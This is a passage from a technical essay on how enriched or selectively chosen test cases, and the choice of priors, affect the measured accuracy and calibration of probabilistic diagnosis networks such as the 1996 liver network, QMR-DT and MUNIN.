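Removing healthy patients does change the total of the system's probabilities. In the unenriched set, the probabilities add up to 54.9 too little for the 100 sick patients and 54.9 too much for the 900 healthy ones, so the errors cancel. Dropping 800 healthy patients removes 48.8 of the excess and none of the shortfall. The total falls from 100 to 51, about half the number of sick patients in the set.

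Undercounting is easy to confuse with underdiagnosis, which means missing diseases that are present more than wrongly reporting diseases that are absent. If we measure underdiagnosis by the average error per patient, this system underdiagnoses in both sets, with an error of 0.549 for each sick patient and 0.061 for each healthy one. It undercounts only in the enriched set. An evaluator who saw both the low true-positive score and the low total could easily think they had the same cause.

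Enrichment also lowers the pooled average, from 0.89 to 0.70, because the sick patients, on whom the system does worse, now make up half the set. A better scoring rule wouldn't prevent this. The Brier score, unlike the 1996 measure, is a proper rule. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for no disease), so lower is better. Prati and Johari show that it is the average of the error among the sick and the error among the healthy, weighted by prevalence. Here those errors are 0.323 and 0.025, so the Brier score is 0.055 on the unenriched set and 0.174 on the enriched one, about three times as high for the same system with the same finding. Prati and Johari recommend reporting the two errors separately.

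The system would look even worse to an evaluator who checked its calibration on the enriched set. Of the 100 patients there who have the finding, 90 are sick, yet the system gives each of them a probability of 0.50. Of the 100 without it, 10 are sick, and the system gives each of them a probability of 0.012. These probabilities are correct for the population the prior describes. Prati and Johari prove that a system can be calibrated at two different prevalences only if it gives every patient a probability of 0 or 1 and is always right.

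Kleinberg and colleagues prove much the same result. When two groups have different rates of disease, a system can't be calibrated in both and also have average scores for the sick and the healthy that match across the groups, unless it predicts perfectly. A general practice and a hospital ward are two such groups. If a finding is equally common among the sick in both places, and equally common among the healthy, a system with one fixed prior will have the same true-positive and true-negative scores in both but be miscalibrated in at least one.

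In the rows with a prior of 0.50, the prior matches the enriched set. The finding now raises the probability to 0.90, and its absence lowers it to 0.10. Both scores are 0.82, so the gap is gone, and the total is right on the enriched set. The gap is also gone on the set of 100 sick and 900 healthy patients, so the prior of 0.50 closes it whether or not it matches the test set. But the system badly overcounts the sick patients in that second set. The 180 patients with the finding each get a probability of 0.90, which adds up to 162, although only 90 of them are sick. The other 820 add 82, for a total of 244 when only 100 patients are sick.

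Developers of machine-learning models often make this mistake by accident. When a disease is rare in their training data, they may balance the data by discarding healthy cases, repeating sick ones or generating artificial sick ones with a method called SMOTE. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of that method, explains that a model trained on balanced data learns the wrong prior, so its probabilities for the rare class are too high. In one of the studies reviewed, C. Yang and colleagues built and externally tested 1,566 models on four health databases. Repeating or discarding cases generally did not improve how well the models ranked patients by risk, and it led them to overestimate the risks. In the worked example, restoring the correct prior would remove the error completely, but real models can be harder to correct. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a study of published clinical risk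 models, cites earlier evidence that standard recalibration did not fully remove the error.

So far the example has had no cut-off. Suppose a doctor treats any probability above 0.50 as a positive diagnosis:

| Assumed prior | Probability with the finding | TP | TN | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 90% | 90% |

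With a prior of 0.05, even patients who have the finding stay below the cut-off, so the system detects nobody. With a prior of 0.20, every patient with the finding is above the cut-off, and the system detects 90% of the sick. The finding is equally informative in both rows, but the true-positive score only roughly doubles, while sensitivity rises from 0 to 90%. Sensitivity then stays at 90% until the prior reaches 0.90, when patients without the finding also reach the cut-off. A wrong prior can therefore leave sensitivity unchanged over a wide range, yet a small change in the prior near the edge of that range can shift it sharply. With a prior of exactly 0.10, patients with the finding are at the cut-off, and the result depends on whether the doctor counts 0.50 as positive.

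As with the true-positive score, test prevalence does not change sensitivity here. It can appear to when people compare groups for which the system is calibrated separately, because the system's probabilities then reflect each group's own rate of disease. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of two groups with outcome rates of 50% and 30%. At every shared cut-off, the system misses fewer cases and raises more false alarms in the group with the higher rate.

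A cut-off that works well at one prevalence may also work badly at another. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) reports that cut-offs tuned on development data did not carry over to data with a different mix of classes, and that accuracy changed by as much as 0.41. Accuracy pools sick and healthy cases, like the last column of the earlier table, so part of such a change can come from their new proportions.

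### Example two: different patients without the disease

The first example changed only the number of healthy patients. Evaluators who collect "interesting" cases usually also change which kinds of healthy patients are included.

Take two diseases, A and B, which occur independently, each with a prior of 0.10. Both can cause the same finding, with a link probability of 0.9, and the leak is 0.1. This is a miniature of the liver network, where, according to Provan, an enlarged liver has four possible disease causes. The noisy-OR rule gives the following picture for 1,000 patients:

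| Patients | Number | Chance of the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Neither disease | 810 | 0.10 |
| A only | 90 | 0.91 |
| B only | 90 | 0.91 |
| Both | 10 | 0.991 |

About 255 patients have the finding, and 92 of them have A, so the posterior probability of A given the finding is 0.36. Without the finding, it is 0.011. The true-positive score for A is 0.332 and the true-negative score is 0.926. These scores satisfy the balance rule, since 0.1 × 0.668 and 0.9 × 0.074 are both about 0.067. The true-positive score is lower than in example one, although the prior is the same, because B could also explain the finding.

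Now the evaluator discards everyone who has neither disease, which leaves 190 patients. All 100 patients with A remain, so the true-positive score stays at 0.332. Of the 900 patients without A, only 90 remain, all with B. The finding was present in 18% of the patients without A before the selection and in 91% afterwards, so the true-negative score for A drops to 0.671.

The choice of comparison patients can move the score in either direction:

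| Patients without A | Share with the finding | TN for A |
|---|---|---|
| Neither disease | 10% | 0.954 |
| Natural mixture | 18% | 0.926 |
| All have B | 91% | 0.671 |

The system, its priors and the patients with A are the same in all three rows. Recruiting only people free of both diseases as the comparison group would make the system look slightly better than it is, while recruiting only people with B would make it look very bad.

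The selection also raised the prevalence of A from 10% to 53%. To isolate that effect, the evaluator could have kept the 100 patients with A and a random 90 of the others. Prevalence would have risen by the same amount, but the true-negative score would have stayed at 0.926, and the probabilities for A would have added up to 40. With 90 patients who all have B, they add up to 63. Both totals are below 100, but the undercounting is milder in the set where the system is worse at recognising A. The extra 23 comes from probability that the system wrongly gives to patients with B. These false alarms partly hide the undercounting, so a total close to the true number of cases is weak evidence that a system is working.

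In the selected set, the average probability of A is 0.332 among patients who have it and 0.329 among those who don't. The system can barely recognise A in these 190 patients because the finding is almost equally common with A and with B, and its likelihood ratio for A has fallen from 5.1 to 1.01. Among ordinary patients, the same finding more than triples the probability of A. An evaluator who saw only the selected set could wrongly conclude that the system can't recognise A in any patients.

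Raising the prior for A to 0.53, to match the test set, would not fix the problem, because the likelihood ratio no longer fits the patients. The system would give patients with the finding a 0.85 probability of A, even though only 53% of them have it. Correcting for prevalence alone assumes that the kind of patients within each group has not changed.

### Reading the scores of 0.73 and 0.97

The balance rule can also run backwards, from a pair of scores to the prior that would produce them:

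π = (1 − TN) / [(1 − TN) + (1 − TP)]

For the 1996 scores this is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.27), or 0.10. The coefficient of discrimination is 0.73 − 0.03, or 0.70. A calibrated system for a single disease would therefore score exactly 0.73 on patients with the disease and 0.97 on those without it if its prior were 0.10 and the findings moved the average probability in each group 70% of the way from the prior to the right answer. This holds when the test set has the disease at its natural rate, so the gap between the scores does not require an enriched test set.

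*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), a machine-learning paper, also infers a prior from a model's own output. It defines the model's "implicit prior" as the prior consistent with its posteriors, and uses it to adjust the model to a new population. In a simulation with deliberately distorted posteriors, estimates of the new population's rates became less accurate as calibration got worse, most of all when the posteriors were underconfident. The reading of 0.10 likewise depends on the assumption that the liver network was calibrated.

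The implied prior of 0.10 is also rough, since rounding alone means it could be anywhere from 0.083 to 0.117. Averaging over several diseases matters far more. Suppose a network covers two diseases equally often in its tests. One has a prior of 0.40 and scores of 0.96 and 0.973, and the other has a prior of 0.0625 and scores of 0.50 and 0.967. Each pair of scores satisfies the balance rule, and the pairs average to 0.73 and 0.97, yet neither prior is 0.10, nor is their average. In the real network, Provan's results for hepatitis suggested a prior of no more than about 1 in 300, so 0.10 can't describe every disease in it.

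Enrichment can also change the true-positive score indirectly when the score combines several diseases. With all the evidence included, Provan's scores were 0.98 for cholangitis and 0.0045 for hepatitis. A test set with equal numbers of the two would have a combined true-positive score of 0.49. With nine cases of cholangitis for each case of hepatitis, it would be 0.88. So if the 1996 team's selection brought in more of the rarer, harder diseases, it could have lowered their average of 0.73 without changing the score for any one disease.

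Averaging over the five phases of evidence does less harm. A disease's prior is the same in every phase and the balance rule holds in each, so the rule also holds for the average, as long as every patient appears in all five phases.

The subnetworks may not have been calibrated even for patients drawn at the natural rates. Pradhan and colleagues cite a proof that, under certain conditions, raising the leaks to make up for a removed disease leaves each finding with its correct probability. But a disease that causes two findings also makes them more likely to occur together, and two separate leaks can't reproduce that. The subnetwork would treat the findings as independent evidence when both might come from one disease it no longer contains. Its posteriors could then be too extreme, and the balance rule would hold only approximately.

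The selection of test cases probably matters most. Henrion and colleagues gave most of their patients at least one disease, much as the evaluator did in example two. As a result, many patients without a given disease would have had a different liver disease with overlapping signs. In example two, this selection lowered the true-negative score. Applying the balance rule in reverse to the selected scores of 0.332 and 0.671 gives a prior of 0.33, but the real prior was 0.10. If something similar happened in 1996, the true-negative score of 0.97 is lower than the network would have scored on a natural mixture of patients, and the implied prior of 0.10 is too high. A true-negative score of 0.99, for instance, would lower the implied prior to 0.036.

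We can't tell from the published averages how much disease the test cases contained. Henrion and colleagues describe their main measure as an average over diseases both present and absent. Such an average has to lie between the true-positive and true-negative scores, and how close it is to each should show the share of diseases present. For BN3, the subnetwork with three diseases, the pooled average in phase 1 was 0.22. Provan's true-positive score for that phase was 0.17, so with a true-negative score near 0.97, the diseases would have to be present more than nine times out of ten. By phase 5, the pooled average over all three subnetworks was 0.978. BN3, with a true-positive score of 0.67, could fit that only if its diseases were present at most about one time in five. Both phases used the same patients, so these figures can't all come from the same calculation on the same cases. Perhaps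 some of the averages cover only diseases that were present, or Provan used different patients.

The 1996 explanation of the gap still does not hold. With the prior fixed, changing the number of sick patients does not change either score, and filling the comparison group with other liver diseases tends to lower the true-negative score, which narrows the gap. The best argument for the explanation is that a prior equal to the test prevalence would have raised the true-positive score, as it did in example one, from 0.451 to 0.82. But setting the prior this way changes the system rather than the test set. Low priors and incomplete evidence are enough to produce the gap on their own.

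Henrion and colleagues were right that a mismatch between priors and test cases affects the results, but it does so by causing undercounting and shifting the pooled average. If they had generated patients at the network's own rates, each disease's true-positive score should have been about the same and its true-negative score at least as high, and the probabilities would have added up to roughly the right number of cases.

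## QMR-DT: hospital-discharge priors tested on teaching cases

Henrion and colleagues knew that their liver network's probabilities were right for its test cases, because they had generated those cases from the full network. QMR-DT, the much larger network for internal medicine, had no such guarantee. Its priors came from hospital statistics, its links from expert opinion and its test cases from a publisher of medical education. When the network ranked a patient's disease too low, any of the three could have been responsible.

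### Turning INTERNIST-1 into a network

INTERNIST-1 was a diagnosis program from the University of Pittsburgh, and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) was its successor for personal computers. Both scored diseases by rules of thumb instead of probabilities. Their shared knowledge base represented more than 20 person-years of work. Shwe, Middleton and colleagues (1991) reused it in a probabilistic model, described in the first part of *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*. They linked each disease to the findings INTERNIST-1 listed under it, and converted the program's frequency ratings into probabilities for those links.

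The priors were harder to derive because the discharge statistics use the International Classification of Diseases, and only about 60% of INTERNIST-1's diseases closely matched one of its codes. When a disease covered several codes, the team added up their discharges. When a code was broader than the disease, its count gave only an upper limit. The team then adjusted gross outliers using clinical judgement. The priors ranged from 0.02 for asthma, angina and diabetes down to 0.00002 for a rare hormonal syndrome.

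The team also adjusted each prior for the patient's age and sex. The statistics gave counts by age and by sex, but not by both together, so the team treated the two as independent:

P(disease | age, sex) = P(disease) × [P(age | disease)/P(age)] × [P(sex | disease)/P(sex)]

If women make up half of all patients but 80% of those with a disease, a woman's prior probability of having it is 1.6 times the overall prior, and a man's is 0.4 times.

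The priors affect the leaks as well. INTERNIST-1's builders had rated how strongly each finding calls for an explanation. For 44 findings, a physician on the QMR-DT team estimated how often a significant disease is the cause when the finding is present. A straight line through these estimates gave a share of 0.39 for the least important findings and 0.92 for the most important. The team then calculated each leak as:

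leak = D × (1 − s)/s

Here s is that share, and D is the probability, given the assumed priors, that one of the network's diseases causes the finding in a random patient. Halving every prior roughly halves D, and therefore every leak. For a patient with two findings that point to one disease, the prior odds halve but each finding's likelihood ratio roughly doubles, so the posterior odds also roughly double. Even if all the priors are too low, QMR-DT's posteriors therefore won't necessarily be too low.

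### How 62 teaching cases became 23

Middleton, Shwe and colleagues (1991), in the second part of *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*, tested the network on cases from Scientific American Medicine, a continuing-education service for doctors. A specialist wrote each case and the editorial staff reviewed it. The service supplied 62 cases, and the team used 23:

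| Reason for removing cases | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Disease missing from QMR's knowledge base | 15 | 47 |
| Disease missing from INTERNIST-1's older knowledge base | 6 | 41 |
| More than one disease | 3 | 38 |
| Used while developing the programs | 15 | 23 |

QMR-DT was certain to fail on the 21 cases whose diseases it didn't contain. Removing them makes sense for testing how well the network diagnoses the diseases it covers, but a doctor can't exclude patients this way. QMR-DT ranked the right disease first in 12 of the final 23 cases, or 52%. If it had done equally well on all 41 cases it covered and failed on the other 21, the figure would have been about 35%.

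Removing the three patients with several diseases probably made the set easier, and it favoured programs that assume a single disease. Middleton and colleagues also ran a version of QMR-DT that allowed only one disease per patient. It ranked the right disease in the top 20 in all 23 cases, while the full network did so in 20 cases. The two versions' ranks did not differ significantly, but they had expected the simpler version to do at least as well, because every patient in the set had only one disease.

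Setting aside 15 cases for development left a small test set but had no obvious effect on the case mix. The team used the first 15 suitable cases to arrive and tested on later ones, so the mix would have shifted only if the service sent cases in a meaningful order.

The average case listed 18 findings as present and 20 as absent. The team kept only findings that the case's author had scored as useful for diagnosis or treatment, which removed many of the irrelevant details in a real patient's record. They also left out results that a doctor would get only after a long investigation, so the cases resemble patients on a first visit to an office, clinic or emergency room, while the priors describe people leaving hospital.

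All 23 patients had a disease that the network covers. Three had heart attacks, two had ulcerative colitis, and 18 other diseases appeared once each. Even a disease with a single case had a prevalence of 4.3% in the test set, more than twice the network's highest prior before adjustment for age and sex. If the disease's prior was 1 in 10,000, its prevalence in the test set was more than 400 times that.

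### Discharge priors against a prior of 1 in 1,000

To find out whether the discharge statistics helped, the researchers gave every disease the same prior, 0.001, and ran the cases again:

| Right disease ranked | Discharge priors | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 10 |
| In the top 5 | 18 | 18 |
| In the top 10 | 20 | 20 |
| In the top 20 | 20 | 21 |

The difference was not statistically significant, and Middleton and colleagues called the network insensitive to uniform priors. Yet with the uniform prior, sarcoidosis fell from 24th to 166th, while coeliac disease rose from 103rd to 4th. In the published ranks, the correct disease ranked lower in six cases, higher in four and the same in 13. (The paper reports 15 changed ranks, not 10, but the result isn't significant either way.) The statistical test is for a consistent advantage, so the result can be non-significant when the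 priors help some patients and hurt others. The researchers also recalculated the leaks from the uniform prior, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of the priors.

Middleton and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the result. One is that the discharge priors were too noisy to help, which is plausible given how loosely the codes matched the diseases. Ng and Abramson (2013), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder*, made the same comparison on a network for lymph-node diseases whose priors came from experts. On 60 classic cases, Pathfinder was right 59 times with the expert priors and 53 times with uniform ones, so good priors can matter. However, its builders had adjusted some of its other probabilities after misdiagnoses on test cases, which may have favoured the version with expert priors. The advantage disappeared when Ng and Abramson added enough noise to the probabilities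 connecting diseases to findings. At one fairly low noise level, Pathfinder was right 78% of the time with expert priors and 80% with uniform ones. In QMR-DT, the probabilities connecting diseases to findings take only five values, and this imprecision may likewise have hidden some of the benefit of its priors.

Diseases may also have had different frequencies in the teaching cases than in hospitals. Suppose two diseases fit a patient's findings equally well, but one has a prior of 0.02 and the other 0.00002. Discharge priors put the common disease first. That ranking would be right for about 1,000 in 1,001 hospital patients with those findings, but for only half the cases in a teaching set with one case of each disease. A set with 20 diseases in 23 cases is closer to the teaching set in this example, so even accurate priors could look useless on it.

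The findings might also have been strong enough to outweigh the priors. The network's highest and lowest priors differ by a factor of 1,000. When two diseases can both cause a finding, its presence can favour one over the other by a factor of up to about 39 (a link of 0.985 against one of 0.025). Two such findings would outweigh the largest difference in priors, and the average case had 38 findings. Strong findings probably explain the nine cases in which the right disease came first with both sets of priors, but they can't explain the large changes for sarcoidosis and coeliac disease. Noisy priors and unusual disease frequencies could both have produced those changes, and 23 cases are too few to tell which mattered more.

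Changing the leaks hurt accuracy more. When the researchers set every leak to 0.00001, the number of cases with the right disease in the top 20 fell from 20 to 16. Giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries, dropped from 1st to 352nd. With leaks that low, any finding that a disease can't cause becomes very strong evidence for some other disease.

### The right order with probabilities that are too low

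Middleton and colleagues compared ranks because the original QMR doesn't produce probabilities. But a rank can't show whether a system is undercounting disease. Suppose that 500 patients at a clinic share a set of findings. Most have none of the diseases A, B and C, and a calibrated system gives each patient the probabilities in the second row. A teaching editor then keeps only the patients who have one of the three diseases:

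| | A | B | C | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at the clinic | 80 | 15 | 5 | 400 |
| Probability for each patient | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Patients in the teaching set | 80 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Probabilities in the teaching set add up to | 16 | 3 | 1 | 80 |

The system undercounts every disease in the teaching set by a factor of five, but it still ranks the right disease first in 80% of cases and in the top three in all of them. It would produce the same ranks with priors that matched the set. Ranks change only if the priors are further off for some diseases than for others, which can happen when a set mixes common and rare diseases.

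A low rank doesn't always mean a low probability, either. Shwe and Cooper ran QMR-DT on a difficult published case of a patient with five diseases. One of them, a narrowed heart valve, ranked fourth but had a probability of 0.80, whereas disease A in the table ranks first with a probability of 0.16. Middleton and colleagues acknowledged that ranks are a limited measure, and suggested that experts could instead judge which program's list best fitted the patient.

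### A prior of zero

One case exposed an error in the priors that no evidence could overcome. It involved a man with primary aldosteronism, a disorder in which the adrenal glands make too much of a hormone that raises blood pressure. (The case is number 45, which isn't among the 23 in the published tables.)

The discharge statistics omitted very small counts, and the QMR-DT team filled the gaps by subtraction. For primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease, the statistics listed 5,000 discharges in total and 4,000 for women, which left 1,000 for men. For primary aldosteronism, both figures were 3,000, so the network's prior probability of the disease in men was zero.

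All four versions of the program that the team had run with discharge priors gave the man's disease a probability of exactly 0, and no findings could raise it, as with the zeros that rounding created in Hepar II. Only the version with uniform priors could give the disease a nonzero probability. The lowest count in the statistics was 2,000, so the team assumed the missing count was between 0 and 2,000, entered 1,000 and ran the case again.

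If a system gives a probability of exactly 0 to a disease that is present, the evaluator should check the system's numbers for errors before considering how common the disease is in the test set.

### Three models on the same 20 cases

Heckerman and Shwe later tested whether a model's structure could make its probabilities too high or too low. They used 20 cases from clinicopathological conferences, where doctors discuss a difficult case before a pathologist gives the answer. Evaluators still use cases of this type. Autopsies had established a total of 46 diagnoses. Nine of the patients had one disease, and the other 11 had between two and five.

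The researchers built three models from the same QMR-DT probabilities. The first was the usual noisy-OR network. The second assumed that each patient had exactly one disease, so the disease probabilities for each patient had to add up to 1. The third updated each disease separately, without accounting for other diseases that might explain the findings.

A small example shows how the models differ. Suppose diseases A and B each have a prior of 0.01, every link is 0.80 and every leak is 0.01. All three models treat A and B alike, so the table gives one probability for both:

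| Findings present | Noisy-OR | One disease only | Each disease separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that A and B can both cause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.999 |
| Three that only A can cause and three that only B can cause | over 0.999 | 0.50 | over 0.999 |

In the first row, the patient almost certainly has just one of the diseases, but separate updating counts the same three findings as full evidence for each. In the second row, the patient almost certainly has both, but the one-disease model has to divide a total probability of 1 between them.

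In the conference cases, the one-disease model also tended to give diseases too little probability, and separate updating gave them too much. In the case where separate updating gave 43 diseases a probability above one half, the one-disease model gave none a probability that high, although the patient had four diseases.

The one-disease model couldn't have scored well on these patients whatever its priors, because it makes each patient's probabilities add up to 1. Even if it gave all the probability to the right diseases, its true-positive score would be at most 20/46, or 0.43, across the 20 cases, and 11/37, or 0.30, for the 11 patients with several diseases. Raising the priors wouldn't help, though an evaluator who saw such scores might think the priors were too low.

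Other comparisons have also found that the choice of model affects performance. *Evaluating the quality of a probabilistic diagnostic system using different inferencing strategies* reports trade-offs between accuracy, reliability and the ability to discriminate between diagnoses among three methods tested on 72 patients with a kidney mass.

The noisy-OR network came closest to the autopsy results overall, but in three of the patients who had a single disease, it ranked that disease 74th, 116th and 212th. Heckerman and Shwe caution that an autopsy shows what the patient had, which may not be what the earlier findings made most likely. Doctors choose conference cases because they are hard, so misleading findings are probably more common in them than in ordinary practice.

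Some of QMR-DT's misses came from the lack of arrows between diseases in its network. In Shwe and Cooper's patient with five diseases, the network gave a probability of 0.99 to primary pulmonary hypertension, which is high blood pressure in the lungs that no other disease explains. It gave 0.00066 to the form the patient actually had, secondary pulmonary hypertension, which another disease causes. Shwe and Cooper attribute this error largely to the missing arrows, in particular one from the narrowed heart valve to secondary pulmonary hypertension. The network's true-positive score for the patient's five diseases was 0.39, and it would have been 0.59 if the network had given the 0.99 to the right form.

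Shwe and Cooper also noticed that the most probable combinations their program sampled contained about ten diseases, although this patient had five and another had three. Low priors alone can't explain this, because they make each extra disease less probable. They suspected the noisy-OR rule, and QMR-DT's low leaks, half of which are below about 0.0002, may have contributed. Leaving a finding to a leak of 0.0002 multiplies a combination's probability by 0.0002, while adding a disease with a prior of 0.001 and a link of 0.50 multiplies it by about 0.0005, so a combination with an extra disease can be more probable than one that leaves the finding unexplained.

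A missing arrow also seems to explain why QMR-DT ranked a thyroid cancer 57th in one of the 23 teaching cases. *A Probabilistic Reformulation of the Quick Medical Reference System* (Shwe, Middleton and colleagues, 2022), a 1990 conference report that later went online, says the patient had a raised level of a thyroid hormone. The case's author attributed this to the contraceptive pill, but QMR-DT has no arrows between findings, so it treated the hormone level as evidence for an inflamed thyroid, which it ranked first, and against the cancer, which its knowledge base doesn't link to a raised level. Uniform priors moved the cancer up only to 22nd, so the discharge priors were at most part of the problem.

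## MUNIN: which population should the prior describe?

The QMR-DT team had used hospital discharge statistics for its priors because they were available. The choice was harder for MUNIN, a network for diseases of the nerves and muscles. Its patients would be referred, and these diseases are far more common among referred patients than in the general population. One could make a good case for taking the prior from either group.

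### A network for nerve and muscle disease

MUNIN interprets electromyography (EMG) examinations, in which a specialist records the electrical activity of muscles and tests how well nerves carry signals. It was developed in a European research project with a Danish coordinator. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, the aim was to build an assistant for every stage of an EMG examination that was robust enough for clinical trials. The project also produced HUGIN, a commercial program for building belief networks. The full MUNIN network has 1,041 nodes, 1,397 arrows and 80,592 parameters, according to bnlearn's *Bayesian Network Repository*. It is more than twice the size of CPCS.

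Each disease in MUNIN is a separate variable or group of variables, so a patient can have several at once. Damage to a single nerve, such as carpal tunnel syndrome, has one variable for severity, one for the type of damage and one for its course over time. Calculating with every disease together is impractical. *A heuristic method for diagnosing multiple diseases in complex medical domains* (Olesen and Andreassen, 1996) therefore considers diseases one at a time, then in pairs, then in threes, and drops the implausible ones after each pass. In one patient, the first pass left 17 candidates. The second ruled out 14, because a general nerve disease explained the findings that had supported them. The remaining three, nerve disease from diabetes and carpal tunnel syndrome in each wrist, were correct.

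Olesen and Andreassen suggest two rules for keeping a disease. The first is to keep it if its probability has risen above its prior, which happens whenever the findings have a likelihood ratio above 1, however low the prior is. The second is to keep it if its probability exceeds a fixed level, in which case a prior that is too low can eliminate a disease the patient has.

### Thirty cases chosen for variety

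Rosenfalck, Andersen and colleagues (1996), in *Evaluation of the diagnostic performance of the expert EMG assistant MUNIN*, tested the system on 30 cases from seven experienced electromyographers. To cover the range of disorders, they asked for patients with motor neurone disease, disorders of the nerve-muscle junction, and different types of muscular dystrophy and polyneuropathy, which affects many nerves at once. The set also included patients with damage to single nerves.

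A set built this way has no natural prevalence. If two of the 30 patients had a rare muscular dystrophy, its prevalence in the set would be 6.7%, and adding three more such patients would raise it to 15%. Both figures would reflect only what the evaluators asked for and what the seven experts could supply, not how common the disease is in a town or a clinic.

The team judged 11 cases by a method they called "almost peer review". Each expert diagnosed the patients in a vocabulary close to MUNIN's, the group discussed the cases to look for a consensus, and the experts then assessed how well MUNIN had done. The team didn't have time to do this for all 30 cases, so for the other 19 they compared MUNIN's diagnosis with that of the expert who had supplied the case.

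The experts concluded that MUNIN performed as well as an experienced neurophysiologist, and were particularly impressed by how it handled conflicting findings and patients with several diseases. The paper's abstract gives no sensitivity or specificity. The experts were also judging the system partly on their own cases, and may have used the patient's history as well as the EMG to diagnose them. If so, MUNIN's diagnosis could have differed from theirs even if it was a correct reading of the EMG.

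### Two defensible priors

Suojanen, Andreassen and Olesen (1999) point out in *The EMG diagnosis* that a disease's prevalence differs greatly between the general population and patients in the EMG laboratory. They call it a paradox that either prevalence can be defended as the correct prior.

Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 has a certain muscle disease, that an EMG finding has a likelihood ratio of 20 for it, and that being referred for EMG has a likelihood ratio of 100. These are invented figures, and they lead to very different conclusions:

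| Evidence added to the population prior | Calculation of the odds | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|
| EMG finding only | 1/999 × 20 | 2% |
| Referral only | 1/999 × 100 | 9% |
| Referral and EMG finding | 1/999 × 100 × 20 | 67% |
| Referral counted twice, and EMG finding | 1/999 × 100 × 100 × 20 | 99.5% |

In a population of one million, 1,000 people have the disease. If doctors refer half of them and 0.5% of everyone else, the clinic sees 500 patients with the disease and about 5,000 without it, so the prior for clinic patients is 9%. If the EMG finding appears in 80% of patients with the disease and 4% of the others, about 600 referred patients have the finding, and 400 of those have the disease. A referred patient with the finding therefore has a 67% probability of having the disease.

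The figure of 2% is correct for a different case, in which the person with the finding was picked at random from the population. Suojanen and colleagues resolve the paradox in much this way. An EMG diagnosis uses only information from the EMG examination, so it rests on a partial view of the patient.

In this clinic, 500 of the referred patients have the disease, but the probabilities from a system with the population prior would add up to only about 13 cases. The low total reveals a real fault here, because these are the patients doctors refer, not a set that an evaluator enriched with cases. The system would undercount just as badly in daily use.

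### Counting the referral twice

The clinic prior of 9% already reflects whatever led doctors to refer these patients. Suppose doctors referred them for muscle weakness. If someone then enters the weakness as a new finding, using the likelihood ratio of 100 from the general population, the system counts it twice and reports a 99.5% probability of disease.

Druzdzel and Díez had a similar disagreement while building their own medical systems. *Combining Knowledge from Different Sources in Causal Probabilistic Models* (2003) describes two hospital doctors building a small system for one disease and one symptom. One wants to use the disease's prevalence in the hospital as the prior. The other objects that the symptom is one reason people come to the hospital, so a hospital prior would count the symptom twice.

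In the example, 1.6% of the town has the disease, compared with 75% of the hospital's patients. The symptom's likelihood ratio also differs between the two groups. In the town, 65% of people with the disease have the symptom and only 0.09% of the others do, a ratio of about 713. The hospital admits three quarters of people with the symptom and very few without it, so many of its disease-free patients have the symptom too, and the ratio falls to 3.8. The probability of disease in a patient with the symptom depends on how the doctors combine these figures:

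| Prior from | Likelihood ratio from | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|
| Town | Town | 0.92 |
| Hospital | Hospital | 0.92 |
| Town | Hospital | 0.06 |
| Hospital | Town | 0.9995 |

Druzdzel and Díez give the first three results, and the last follows from the same figures. The double-counting objection is therefore wrong if the prior and the likelihood ratio both come from the hospital, because the lower likelihood ratio there exactly offsets the higher prior. The doctors in the example choose the town's prior and the hospital's likelihood ratio. Their system then gives a 6% probability of disease to patients whose actual chance is 92%, an error that an evaluator could easily blame on the test set.

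Knottnerus (1987), in *The Effects of Disease Verification and Referral on the Relationship Between Symptoms*, had already shown that patterns of consultation and referral can bias sensitivity, specificity and likelihood ratios. Druzdzel and Díez later discovered that Knottnerus had published a version of their example before they did.

EMG findings are safer to transfer between populations, because the examination comes after the referral and can't influence it. Druzdzel and Díez prove that a test keeps the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations if its result doesn't affect who gets referred and depends only on the disease. This may not hold when the disease varies in severity, since severe disease may both prompt a referral and produce clearer EMG findings. MUNIN's severity variables should help, because the chance of a finding at each level of severity can stay the same even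 though the priors for mild and severe disease would still differ between the town and the clinic.

Taking every number from the clinic can also give wrong answers. Druzdzel and Díez give a second example, in which either of two symptoms can bring a patient to hospital. A model built entirely from hospital figures gives a patient with both symptoms a 0.166 probability of disease, instead of the correct 0.976. (The paper prints a population prior of 1 in 100,000, but its results match 1 in 20,000.) The model wrongly treats the symptoms as independent among hospital patients without the disease. Each symptom occurs in 29% of those patients, so the model predicts that 8.5% of them have both. Only 0.04% do, because one symptom is enough to get a patient admitted and having both by chance is very rare.

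The same effect can distort the priors for combinations of diseases. Suojanen and colleagues (2001) say in *A method for diagnosing multiple diseases in MUNIN* that each diagnosis has a small prior, but not so small that two diseases at once can be ignored. Suppose two independent diseases each affect 1 person in 1,000, and doctors refer half of the people with only one of them, three quarters of those with both, and 0.5% of everyone else. Each disease then affects about 1 in 12 referred patients. A clinic model that treated the diseases as independent would expect about 1 patient in 140 to have both, but only about 1 in 8,000 does.

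Adding an arrow between the two symptoms, or between the two diseases, can correct a clinic model. But experts would struggle to estimate the arrow's probabilities, because it represents a side effect of referral and not anything in the body. Druzdzel and Díez therefore recommend modelling the general population. They admit that this is also difficult, because experts' experience comes mostly from selected patients.

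### A variable for what the referring doctor found

Suojanen and colleagues propose adding variables called FIDL-factors, short for "Found In Doctor's Lab", which summarise the symptoms, signs, laboratory results and other findings that led to the referral. In the muscle-disease example, the system could keep its population prior of 1 in 1,000 and include a variable for the weakness that the referring doctor found, with a likelihood ratio of 100. Adding the EMG finding then gives a probability of 67% without counting any evidence twice.

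This approach also avoids estimating how often doctors refer patients. If referral depends only on the symptom, the referral adds no information once the symptom has been entered into the system.

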